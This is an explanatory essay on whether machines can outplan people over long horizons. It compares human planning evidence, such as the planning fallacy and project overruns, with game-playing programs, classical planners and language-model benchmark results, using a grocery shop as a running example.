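# Can machines outplan people over long horizons, and can any plan be infallible?

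## What is a plan, and what makes planning long-range and open-ended?

Planning is choosing actions in advance to reach a goal. People do it when they book a holiday or build a bridge, and programs do it when they route a delivery van or pick a chess move. Most planning programs used to work on problems where a programmer could write down every rule. AI agents now also attempt problems where that isn't possible. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human help between steps. Companies have begun to give agents whole projects, such as running a shop.

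Can machines plan better than people when the goal is years away and the world keeps changing? Can any plan, whoever made it, be certain to succeed? These questions are separate because a planner could outperform every living person and still fail often. Answering them requires a few terms, and opening a shop illustrates nearly all of them.

### The parts of a plan

Suppose someone wants to open a small grocery. The *state* of her project at any moment includes how much cash she has, whether she has a lease, and what stock she holds. An *action* turns one state into another. Signing a lease, for example, turns cash into premises and an obligation to keep paying. Her *goal* is a condition she wants a later state to meet, such as a profit in the third year. Her *plan* is the set of actions she chooses in advance to reach that goal. It may include branches for different outcomes, such as asking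 her brother for money if the bank refuses the loan. A *planner* is any person, organisation or program that produces plans.

Poole and Mackworth (2023) describe planning as a map in *Forward Planning*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook. Each state is a point, each possible action is an arrow from one point to another, and a plan is a path along the arrows from the starting point to a point where the goal is met.

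The grocer cannot see the arrows, so she has to guess that cutting the price of milk will bring in more customers, and how many. Her description of how actions change the world is her *world model*, and it may be wrong or incomplete. Andon Labs puts AI agents in charge of real shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) reports that in these businesses a lead agent directs sub-agents for purchasing and customer messages, while people do the physical work. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of Mona, the agent that manages its café in Stockholm. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The plan to buy and cook eggs is sound in a café with a stove. More careful search would not have fixed it, because a planner searches inside its model, and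 Mona's model was wrong about the kitchen.

A *policy* covers more than a plan, because it is a rule for what to do in every situation that may arise, including unexpected ones. "Reorder milk when fewer than twenty cartons remain" is only a small part of a policy. A complete policy would also cover what to do if the fridge broke down during a dairy strike.

The *planning horizon* is how far ahead a plan reaches. In *Agent Design Space*, Poole and Mackworth distinguish planners that look a fixed number of stages ahead, planners that look as many stages ahead as it takes to reach the goal, and planners whose task never ends. A grocer opening a shop plans in all three ways. She budgets for the three years of her lease, prepares until the shop opens, and restocks for as long as it stays in business.

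### Why looking ahead is expensive

Suppose the grocer has 10 options at each step. Two steps give 10 × 10 = 100 possible sequences, and three give 1,000. In general, b choices per step over d steps give b^d sequences, so 10 choices over 20 steps give 10^20, or a hundred billion billion. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster could plan only three more steps ahead in the same time.

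This is a modest problem. Chess offers about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a game runs to about 80 moves, which makes more than 10^120 sequences. The number of states also grows quickly. Poole and Mackworth point out that thirty yes-or-no facts can describe over a billion different states, though thirty facts would cover only a very simple shop.

So nobody plans by checking every sequence. The crudest remedy is pruning, which means throwing out options without following them up. The grocer doesn't work out what she would stock at a site she can't afford. If pruning cuts her options from 10 to 5 at every step, 5^20 sequences remain, about 95 trillion, and the same computer can check them in a little over a day. But unless she can show that a discarded option was hopeless, she may have thrown out the best plan with it.

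She can also stop looking before the end and use a rule of thumb (a *heuristic*) to judge how promising her position is at that point. She can tell that a busy street with no other grocer is a good sign without simulating three years of trading. If she looks six steps ahead and then estimates, she has a million sequences to consider. Chess programs also search ahead and then estimate. How well this works depends on how accurate the estimate is.

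Subgoals reduce the search the most. If the grocer splits her 20 steps into four stages of five (find premises, arrange supplies, hire staff, open) and can plan each separately, she faces 4 × 10^5, or 400,000, sequences. But she may not be able to plan them separately, since the cheapest premises may have no room for the freezer that the supply plan needs. Poole and Mackworth give a similar example of a program that arranges holidays, which should not book flights to a place with no accommodation, or accommodation in a place with no flights.

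Thinking also takes time, and circumstances can change in the meantime. A perfect site is no use if the landlord rents it to someone else while the planner is still deciding. Poole and Mackworth illustrate the trade-off with a made-up program whose answers improve the longer it runs, but which incurs a steady penalty for delay. It does best to compute for about 2.5 units of time and then act. After 4.3 units, the penalty outweighs the improvement, and the program would have done better to act on its first guess.

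### Fixed plans and revised plans

The other way to cope is to plan less at the start and more along the way. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026), a paper on planning programs, uses engineers' terms to call a classical plan "open-loop", because its sequence of actions runs to the end whatever happens, and a policy "closed-loop", because it picks each action based on the current state.

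The grocer could plan a branch for each possible surprise, but the branches multiply quickly. If each of 20 steps can turn out just two ways, a plan for every combination has 2^20 endings, about a million. *Replanning* avoids most of that work. She plans one promising course, takes the first step, observes what happened and revises the rest, so she doesn't have to prepare for all the outcomes that don't occur.

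*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents and long tasks, concludes that how often a planner should revise its plan depends more on the uncertainty of its surroundings than on its sophistication. A full plan works well when conditions stay stable long enough for it to remain valid. In one experiment the survey reviews, agents that made a full plan and revised it only when needed were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before every action, and they used between a third and half as many tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. But those were well-defined data-handling tasks, very different from running a grocery, and Chen and colleagues say that there is still no clean test of the link between uncertainty and planning style.

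Some actions are final, too. After the grocer signs a three-year lease she can revise everything except the lease.

### Three measures of length

"Long-range" can mean many steps, much calendar time or much skilled work, and a task is often long in one of these senses but not the others. A shop owner can order a custom-built counter in one step and twenty minutes, then wait ten weeks for it to arrive. A stocktake takes a thousand steps but only one evening. Finding out why the shop loses money every Tuesday may take a good analyst forty hours and lead to a single decision.

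Counting steps is the easiest way to measure a task's length, and probably the most misleading. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents break down, notes that agents controlling a body can collapse on tasks of only a few actions, while web agents stay robust at similar counts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) separates the length a task requires from the length of the actual run, since repeated failures can stretch twenty operations into eighty. It describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to the wrong person, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of the 98 actions in the 22-minute run, only two changed anything in the outside world, and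 both were mistakes.

Calendar time has the opposite fault, because so much of it is waiting. That leaves working time, the measure used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long an AI can work independently, since AI systems are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task is one where each step depends on what the earlier steps revealed, as in tracking down a fault in a complex system.

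By that standard, a task doesn't last three years just because the grocer's lease does. The 156 weekly milk orders are mostly the same ten-minute job repeated. But learning what the neighbourhood will buy and rebuilding the shop around it is slow work that doesn't split into separate short jobs.

### Closed and open-ended settings

Chess is the standard example of a closed setting. The rules define every legal move and what counts as checkmate, both players see the whole board, and a program's model of the game is exact. Textbook planning problems are even simpler. In *Deterministic Planning*, Poole and Mackworth start by assuming a single agent, actions with predictable effects, no outside events, and a world the planner can fully observe.

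A shop breaks all of these assumptions. Rivals and suppliers make their own plans, a price cut may or may not bring anyone in, the council digs up the street, and the grocer never sees the people who look through the window and walk on. A setting is *open-ended* when the possible actions, events and measures of success are not all listed beforehand. Backgammon is uncertain but not open-ended, because a player can list every roll of the dice and every reply. The grocer might sublet the back room, switch to wholesale or start selling lunches, and no rulebook lists every option. In the formula b^d, b is about 35 for chess, but nobody can give a figure for a shop.

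Success is just as loosely defined. When Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026, it gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. That goal left open when the profit was due and how much the staff could be made to bear for it. A shop that must profit by month three would be run differently from one that has until year three. Luna hired employees, muddled their schedules, placed large unnecessary orders and forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. They seem to have been right. Schäfer (2026), in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reported in September that the shop was losing money, though its employees were content. Mona's café was not profitable either. In November, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running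 a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, counted fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and on many of those days the bill for Mona's tokens matched or exceeded the takings.

### Better than whom, and certain of what?

The losses don't show that machines can't plan a shop, since plenty of shops with human managers lose money too. Testing whether a machine plans better than people requires comparing it with human planners. An infallible plan, however, must reach its goal whatever happens. If Luna's shops survived 60% of the time and comparable human-run shops 50%, Luna would be the better planner but far from infallible. In noughts and crosses, a bright child can learn a policy that never loses, so a program that follows it is infallible in that sense but no better than a child who has learned it.

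A fair comparison would give a human manager the same $100,000, the same kind of lease and the same market data, and would cover many shops, because a good location can make any manager look skilled. It would also need to distinguish planning from acting, since a muddled staff rota may be a failure to carry out a decent plan. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in the *Introduction* to their textbook, treat acting, planning and learning as separate functions.

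The result also depends on which people the machine is compared with. METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the AI, which is the right idea. But the testers are new to each task, and METR says that they probably take longer than a professional who does such work every day, and that top engineers would be faster than its testers. A machine can therefore beat one competent person who is new to the task and still lose to an expert team. It may also lose to people who use AI tools themselves. That comparison should matter most to a real grocer, since she can take a machine's advice and keep the lease in her own name. Whether she and the machine together would outplan the machine alone depends on how often she overrules it and how often she is right to do so.

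## How well do people plan far ahead?

Researchers usually judge human planning by comparing what people expected with what happened. This is easiest when a plan has a deadline and a budget, so much of the evidence concerns delays and overspending. That evidence measures forecasting more directly than planning. If a grocer expects to open her shop in March and opens it in June, her forecast was wrong, but her plan may still have been good if nobody could have opened the shop sooner.

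### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, named this the *planning fallacy*. They argued that people rely on the *inside view*, which considers the details of their own project, such as the lease, the shelving and the licence, even when they have good figures for the *outside view*, which considers how long similar projects usually take.

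The inside view goes wrong partly because small risks add up. Suppose 20 independent problems could delay the grocer's opening, and each has a 5% chance. The chance that she escapes all of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so she will probably be delayed even though each problem is unlikely. The outside view doesn't require her to think of all 20, because the opening dates of other shops already include whatever delayed them.

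In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada to predict when they would hand in their honours theses. The students expected to take 33.9 days on average. They actually took an average of 55.5 days, not counting four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% met their best estimate. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Only 48.7% finished by that date, though nearly all of them should have.

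The estimates were still useful, because students who predicted longer times tended to take longer. The correlation was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. A tutor could have made the forecasts considerably more accurate by adding three weeks to each.

In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while making predictions. Participants talked mainly about how the coming work would go, and they attributed earlier delays to one-off outside causes. When the researchers told participants to connect their past experience with the new prediction, the optimism disappeared. People who predicted when someone else would finish overestimated how long the work would take. *Backward planning*, a study of whether planning backwards from the finish improves predictions, notes that researchers have found the same optimism in personal, academic and work-related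 tasks.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to correct forecasts. The planner picks a class of similar projects, finds their average, makes her own guess, and then moves the guess towards the average. The less predictable such projects are, the further she moves it. If m is the average, g is her guess and r is predictability on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple version of the corrected forecast is m + r(g − m). Suppose similar shops took an average of 30 weeks to open, the grocer guesses 14, and r is 0.25. Her corrected forecast is 30 + 0.25 × (14 − 30), or 26 weeks.

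The outside view works only if a planner can find similar projects. Kahneman and Tversky warned that long-term forecasters never have directly relevant data, because the outcomes that matter lie in the distant future. They gave predicting when leukaemia will be cured as an example of a nearly unique problem. So the outside view helps least with the longest and most novel plans.

### Large projects

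The planning expert Bent Flyvbjerg has spent decades collecting the results of much bigger projects. His database covers more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business. He and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote for the Next Big Idea Club that nearly 48% of the projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% did both and also delivered the expected benefits.

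A score of 0.5% is very low, since three tosses of a fair coin all land heads 12.5% of the time. But the test is harsh, because a railway that carries slightly fewer passengers than promised presumably fails along with one that nobody rides. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) reports that in an earlier sample of 2,062 projects, dams cost on average 96% more than estimated, rail projects 40% more and roads 24% more. Benefits were much closer to forecast, averaging 94% of the predicted level overall, but only 66% for rail projects.

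For computing projects, even the average cost overrun may mislead planners. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) reports that the largest overruns follow a power law so extreme that no stable average exists. In such a distribution, each time the size of the overrun doubles, the number of projects that exceed it falls by less than half. A few huge overruns therefore add more to the total than all the ordinary ones, and the average tends to rise as researchers add more projects. A manager who budgets for a typical overrun is not prepared for a rare one that could bankrupt the company.

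Flyvbjerg's projects are not a random sample. For the first large sample, described in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl found 343 transport projects with cost data that looked usable, then rejected 85 because the data were too poor. Of the remaining 258 projects, worth about $90 billion, 86% cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28%. The researchers thought the sample probably understated overruns, because managers with terrible overruns have a reason to hide them. But scandalous projects also attract auditors and journalists, which could make the sample overstate them.

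Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, objected that outsiders cannot check the data behind such studies, so he used public records to examine all 138 major road schemes that England's highways agency completed between 2001 and 2016. The typical scheme overran by 2.4%, and total underspending exceeded total overspending. But 42% of the schemes came in on or under budget, slightly below the 48% in Flyvbjerg's database. The two datasets therefore differ more in the size of overruns than in their frequency.

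Part of the gap comes from using different averages. Chapman uses the median, the overrun of the middle project in the ranking, while Flyvbjerg uses the mean, which changes much more if the worst overrun doubles. Chapman cites a study of 620 Norwegian road projects with a mean overrun of 7.88% and a median of 1.96%. Roads are also the project type with the smallest overruns in Flyvbjerg's data, and an agency that builds dozens of similar roads has the record of past projects that the outside view needs.

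### Mistakes or deliberate understatement?

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl concluded that the low estimates were best explained by lying. They argued that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and that forecasters would learn from them, but most estimates were too low and they had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg later quoted an engineer who explained that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

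Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo disagreed with Flyvbjerg in a 2003 exchange in the *Harvard Business Review*, challenging his assumption that people, and experts in particular, will learn from their own and others' mistakes. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman eventually agreed that both causes operate, and that deliberate understatement matters most when a lot of money and political pressure are involved. The thesis students had no funding body to mislead, so that motive can't explain their underestimates. Kahneman and Tversky had also noted that people underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for it.

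Projects can also go over budget more often than under it even when planners are neither optimistic nor lying. Suppose ten towns each propose a tram line that would cost $100 million, and their honest estimates range from $70 million to $130 million. If the ministry funds the three proposals with the lowest estimates, all three will overrun, even though the ten estimates were right on average. Flyvbjerg similarly writes that the projects that look best on paper are the ones that win approval. This selection effect weakens the case that planners lie, because researchers mostly see the estimates for projects that someone chose to build.

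The argument has since turned bitter. *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) attacked the 2002 paper's methods and called its conclusions unfounded. Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors, including Lovallo, replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, where they warned against mixing inconsistent baselines. The baseline matters because estimates change as a project develops. A light rail line in Los Angeles gained safer crossings, new fences and better pavements after its approval, so its planners could say the extra money bought a different project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the estimate from the time of the decision to build, because it was the only one the people making that decision had.

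When comparing people with machines, it matters a great deal whether overruns come from honest mistakes or deliberate underestimates. An official who halves an estimate to win approval may privately have an accurate one. His overrun is evidence about his honesty rather than his ability to plan, and a better planner would not prevent it, because he could halve a machine's estimate just as easily.

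### How many steps people look ahead

Psychologists study planning with games and puzzles, in which they can count the steps. Most model it as a search through a tree of possible actions, according to *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026). People search only a small part of the tree. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) describes human planning as efficient because it concentrates on relatively few options.

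People sometimes dismiss the wrong options when they plan ahead. In an experiment described in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), people planned sequences of choices that led to gains and losses. As soon as they came to a large loss, they stopped considering what might follow it, even when this left them much worse off overall. A grocer who plans like this would reject a refit that loses $5,000 this month and earns an extra $9,000 next month, because she would never consider next month. Many long plans begin with a loss, including most investments and nearly all education.

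Practice helps people plan further ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. They wanted a game simpler than chess, where search depth is hard to measure, but hard enough that good players had room to plan deeply. Players searched deeper as they improved, according to *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study. Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers, told SciTechDaily that even modest practice can deepen planning, but that it was crucial to connect planning in the laboratory with planning in real life. Planning a few more moves in a board game is much less than what running a shop for three years requires.

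Outside games, experts often don't search through options at all. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied people who make decisions under pressure. A fire lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed into the burning basement. He had reacted to a scene that didn't match the kitchen fires he knew, without working out where the fire was.

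When experts meet something unfamiliar, they run a simulation in their heads. Klein found that these simulations usually include about three causal factors and six transitions between states. A grocer who considers rent, staff, suppliers and a nearby competitor already has more than three factors to think about. But this limit applies to unaided thought, and she can also use a spreadsheet and consult an accountant.

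### Judging events years away

Long plans depend on forecasts, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known tests of how accurate forecasts are. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on 284 experts who had given probabilities for political and economic events over roughly two decades. On average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends. Their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who fitted everything to one big theory.

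They were also overconfident, and so are people with money at stake. Flyvbjerg recounts an experiment in which the finance chiefs of large American companies gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the next year's stock-market return. About 20% of the results should have fallen outside the ranges, but 67% did. A planner whose ranges are that narrow won't prepare for most of what happens.

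Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence services began a forecasting tournament, and his team entered with thousands of volunteers. The team called the top 2% *superforecasters*. They mostly kept their lead in later years, which would not have happened if they had only been lucky. They forecast events 300 days away more accurately than ordinary volunteers forecast events 100 days away. But few of the questions were about events much more than a year away.

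In 2023, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published a rare test of long-range forecasts, which experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. One plausible reason is that a weapons programme takes years and leaves traces, while a state can break up in months. Both subjects favoured forecasters, because borders and nuclear status change slowly and a forecast of "no change" is usually right. Still, the test shows that there is no single number of years beyond which human judgement becomes useless.

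### Where people learn to do better

Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions in which experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters, accountants and test pilots perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers perform badly. Shanteau attributes the successful professions' performance to repeating similar tasks and getting quick, clear feedback. Without that feedback, people can practise for years and keep making the same mistakes. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right and can have thousands of results to learn from within a few years, whereas someone who plans dams that take ten years to build might see four finished in a career.

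This supports Kahneman and Lovallo against Flyvbjerg. Estimates did not improve in seventy years, but that is weaker evidence of lying if the estimators rarely found out how their projects ended, or had moved to other jobs by then.

But feedback can't be the whole explanation. Stockbrokers find out every day how their shares did, yet they are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. Their problem is that other traders have already acted on most of what they know. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because planets move regularly. Professions with good feedback also tend to have predictable subjects, so Shanteau's list can't show how much feedback and predictability each contribute.

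### How long projects succeed anyway

British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a railway would reach the west coast by 1881. Workers completed the railway in 1885, four years late, as Buehler and colleagues recount in their list of famous delays.

People often finish long projects that no one planned in full. When President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing in 1961, NASA had not yet decided how to get there. It chose a method the following year, then tested parts of the job in a series of missions. Apollo 8 circled the moon, Apollo 10 rehearsed everything except the landing, and Apollo 11 landed. Engineers could revise the plan for each mission after seeing what had gone wrong on the previous one.

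NASA also corrected for its optimism. According to Flyvbjerg, its engineers first estimated $10 billion for Apollo. The agency's leaders told them they were wrong to assume everything would work, and the engineers raised their estimate to $13 billion. The leaders then made it $20 billion, and the programme finished on budget. The higher estimate gave Congress a better idea of the programme's cost but didn't reduce it.

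Some governments routinely make this correction. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) lists percentages for planners to add to their estimates, based on the record of similar projects. The addition is 4% to 51% for stations and terminal buildings, and 10% to 200% for computer systems. These wide ranges reflect real uncertainty, but they are little help to a planner who needs a single figure.

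Institutions can also supply the feedback that individuals lack. England's highways agency usually reviews each major road one or five years after it opens. In the second half of the period Chapman studied, the typical scheme cost 6% less than budgeted, which he attributes to better estimates, stricter approval and lessons from earlier schemes. More generous budgets could have produced the same result without any improvement in building. But the roads seem to have been worth building, since the agency itself judged that 93% of them had benefits at least equal to their cost.

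### Two readings of the human record

*Headroom* is the gap between how well people do a task and the best any planner could do. A poor human record may mean there is plenty of headroom, or that the task is nearly impossible and people are already near the limit. Sotala observes that prediction can have limits without people being close to them. People's mistakes also don't prove that anyone could have avoided them.

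People could certainly do better at planning for everyday deadlines and at forecasting political questions up to about a year ahead. A bias is avoidable if an instruction to remember past projects removes it, and if the same forecasters beat everyone else year after year, the rest could have done better with the information they had. The near-chance results at five years are harder to interpret, because either bad forecasting or unforeseeable events could produce them.

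One way to tell these apart is to give forecasters more data, more time and better tools, and see whether their errors keep shrinking. If several very different methods all stop improving at the same point, they have probably reached a limit, although they may all be missing the same thing. In a few subjects, scientists can estimate the limit directly. Meteorologists, for instance, can measure how quickly tiny errors in their starting data grow until they spoil the forecast (an effect called chaos), but nobody has a comparable figure for the grocery trade.

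Researchers could also build a simulated shop, compute a nearly perfect policy for it, and measure precisely how far short of that policy people fall. The result would apply only to a shop whose rules the researchers had written.

If an AI system reliably beats the best human forecasters on the same questions with the same information, that proves human forecasts had room to improve, but a failure proves little, since a better system might succeed. These contests also test forecasts rather than plans. A fair trial of plans would take years and many shops, and it would have to judge planners by what they achieved instead of by how well they matched a budget. The grocer can't run that trial on her own, because she can't open the same shop twice to compare two plans.

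## Where do machines already plan better than people?

Machines most clearly outplan people in board games, where a program can return to the same position thousands of times and try a different move each time. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with rules written by its programmers. That approach failed in Go, a game of surrounding territory with black and white stones, because Go offers far more moves than chess and nobody could write good enough scoring rules. DeepMind's program AlphaGo instead learned to judge positions, at first by studying human games. It beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without studying any human games.

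### How a game program chooses a move

AlphaZero has two parts. One is a neural network that takes in a position, gives each legal move a probability according to how promising it looks, and estimates the chance of winning. The other is a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which uses those numbers to decide which continuations to examine. It builds a tree of positions that could follow from the current one, in rounds of four steps:

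1. *Selection.* The program starts at the current position and follows the highest-scoring move at each turn until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. *Expansion.* It adds that position to the tree.
3. *Evaluation.* The network estimates the chance of winning from the new position and gives a probability to each move that could come next.
4. *Backing up.* The program adds this estimate to the average of every move on the path it followed, so a bad position ten moves ahead lowers the score of the move that led towards it.

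During selection, the program has to divide its time between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. It scores each move with a rule called PUCT, which in a common form is:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, and P is the probability the network assigned to the move. n is the number of times the program has tried this move, and N is the total number of tries across all moves from this position. The constant c sets how much exploring counts. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

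Suppose the program has used 16 rounds on three moves, c is 1, and results range from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Move | P | n | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The network gave C a low probability, but the program's only try of C went well, so it tries C again. This time it reaches a position the network rates at 0.30. C's average falls to 0.45 and its score to 0.59, so the program tries A next. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often, which here is A. It replans at every turn by searching again after the opponent replies.

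The program uses the same two shortcuts as the grocer, pruning and estimating, but it has learned how to do both. Its pruning is also never final. The exploration term of a neglected move keeps growing as N grows, so a long enough search will return to a move that started badly. The people in Huys and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, stopped looking when they reached a large loss.

The search also trains the network. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues studied it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). It learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, by playing against itself and then adjusting its network to predict which moves the search ranked highest and who won. A better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. After training equivalent to more than 15,000 days on a single graphics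 processor, the network without any search played about as well as a top-100 European player.

In Go, the gap between people and machines can be measured in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player starts with. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, which gave him a lead of about 18 points before the first move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Observers had thought that winning even one game would be a good result for him. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop computing while he thought, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He lost the first game badly, then won the other two by avoiding fights and protecting his lead. So the best human seems to be about two stones weaker than KataGo at 20 seconds per move, and probably further behind when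 it has more time to compute.

### Programs that plan from a list of actions

Game programs need an opponent and a board. Classical planning programs are more general, because they accept any problem that someone can write down in a formal language. The usual one is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain it with a truck that has to deliver a package from Paris to London. The description lists the objects, the starting state, the goal and the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which hold afterwards:

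- Action: drive truck T from city X to city Y.
- Preconditions: T is in X, and X is connected to Y.
- Effects: T is in Y and no longer in X.

The planner starts from the first state, finds every action whose preconditions hold, works out the state each would produce, and continues from the most promising of these states. The plan here is to load the package, drive to London and unload.

With hundreds of trucks and packages, the planner needs a way to judge which states are promising. A common method is to solve an easier version of the problem in which nothing ever stops being true, so a truck that drives to London is also still in Paris. The length of that easier plan roughly indicates how far away the real goal is. LAMA, a planner that Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal described in 2010, also counts *landmarks*, facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. For example,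 the package has to be in a truck at some point, so that landmark is still ahead until someone loads the package.

A classical planner only returns plans that work according to its description of the problem. That guarantee is valuable, but it applies to the real world only as far as the description is accurate and complete. The example omits the English Channel, ferry times and customs, so a valid plan could still leave the package stuck in Calais.

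### Language models on the same problems

Language models, which learn mainly from text, were poor at these problems for years. In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. Their tests included Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) reviews many studies in which language models failed at problems that people find fairly easy. Models that could solve a small Blocksworld problem often failed at a bigger one, which suggested that they hadn't learned a method for solving such problems.

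Those results are now out of date. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, and gave them to language models and classical planners. The models had no outside tools, and the planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. A program checked every plan, and only correct plans counted.

The problems were also much harder than the early ones. PlanBench, Valmeekam and colleagues' test set, has Blocksworld problems with at most 5 blocks and shortest solutions of at most 16 steps. The new set goes up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

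Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the test with every name, such as "drive" or "truck", replaced by a random string. A classical planner uses names only as labels, so its score doesn't change. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about trucks, and this test measures how much its score depends on that text.

| Planner | Problems solved, original names | Problems solved, random names |
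|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (2023 competition winner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 matched the planner LAMA, but its score fell by about a quarter when the names were removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in 2026, beat both competition winners, and its score fell by less than 6% without the names.

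Gemini's total fell less, and its recognition of some disguised domains can't account for much of that success. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, from their structure alone, so it could have drawn on solutions from its training. But it solved seven fewer problems than before in those four domains, and also only seven fewer in the four it never identified.

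The models and the classical planners do well in different domains. GPT-5 solved all 45 problems in Spanner, a domain with a repetitive pattern of actions, while the planner LAMA solved 15. In Rovers, where vehicles have to share out exploration tasks, LAMA solved 34 and GPT-5 only 14. GPT-5 also produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. But some of the models' plans were longer than necessary. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks from scratch. The test accepted any valid plan, and classical planners are still far better at finding the shortest one. They also need far less computing power. They often finish within seconds on one core, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

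Corrêa and colleagues compared programs with other programs, not with people. A patient person with a notebook could also put 477 blocks on a table. But the experts Klein studied usually imagined about six changes of state when they simulated a situation mentally, so it's safe to say that nobody could do the whole task in their head, and that most people with notebooks would make a mistake somewhere in a thousand steps.

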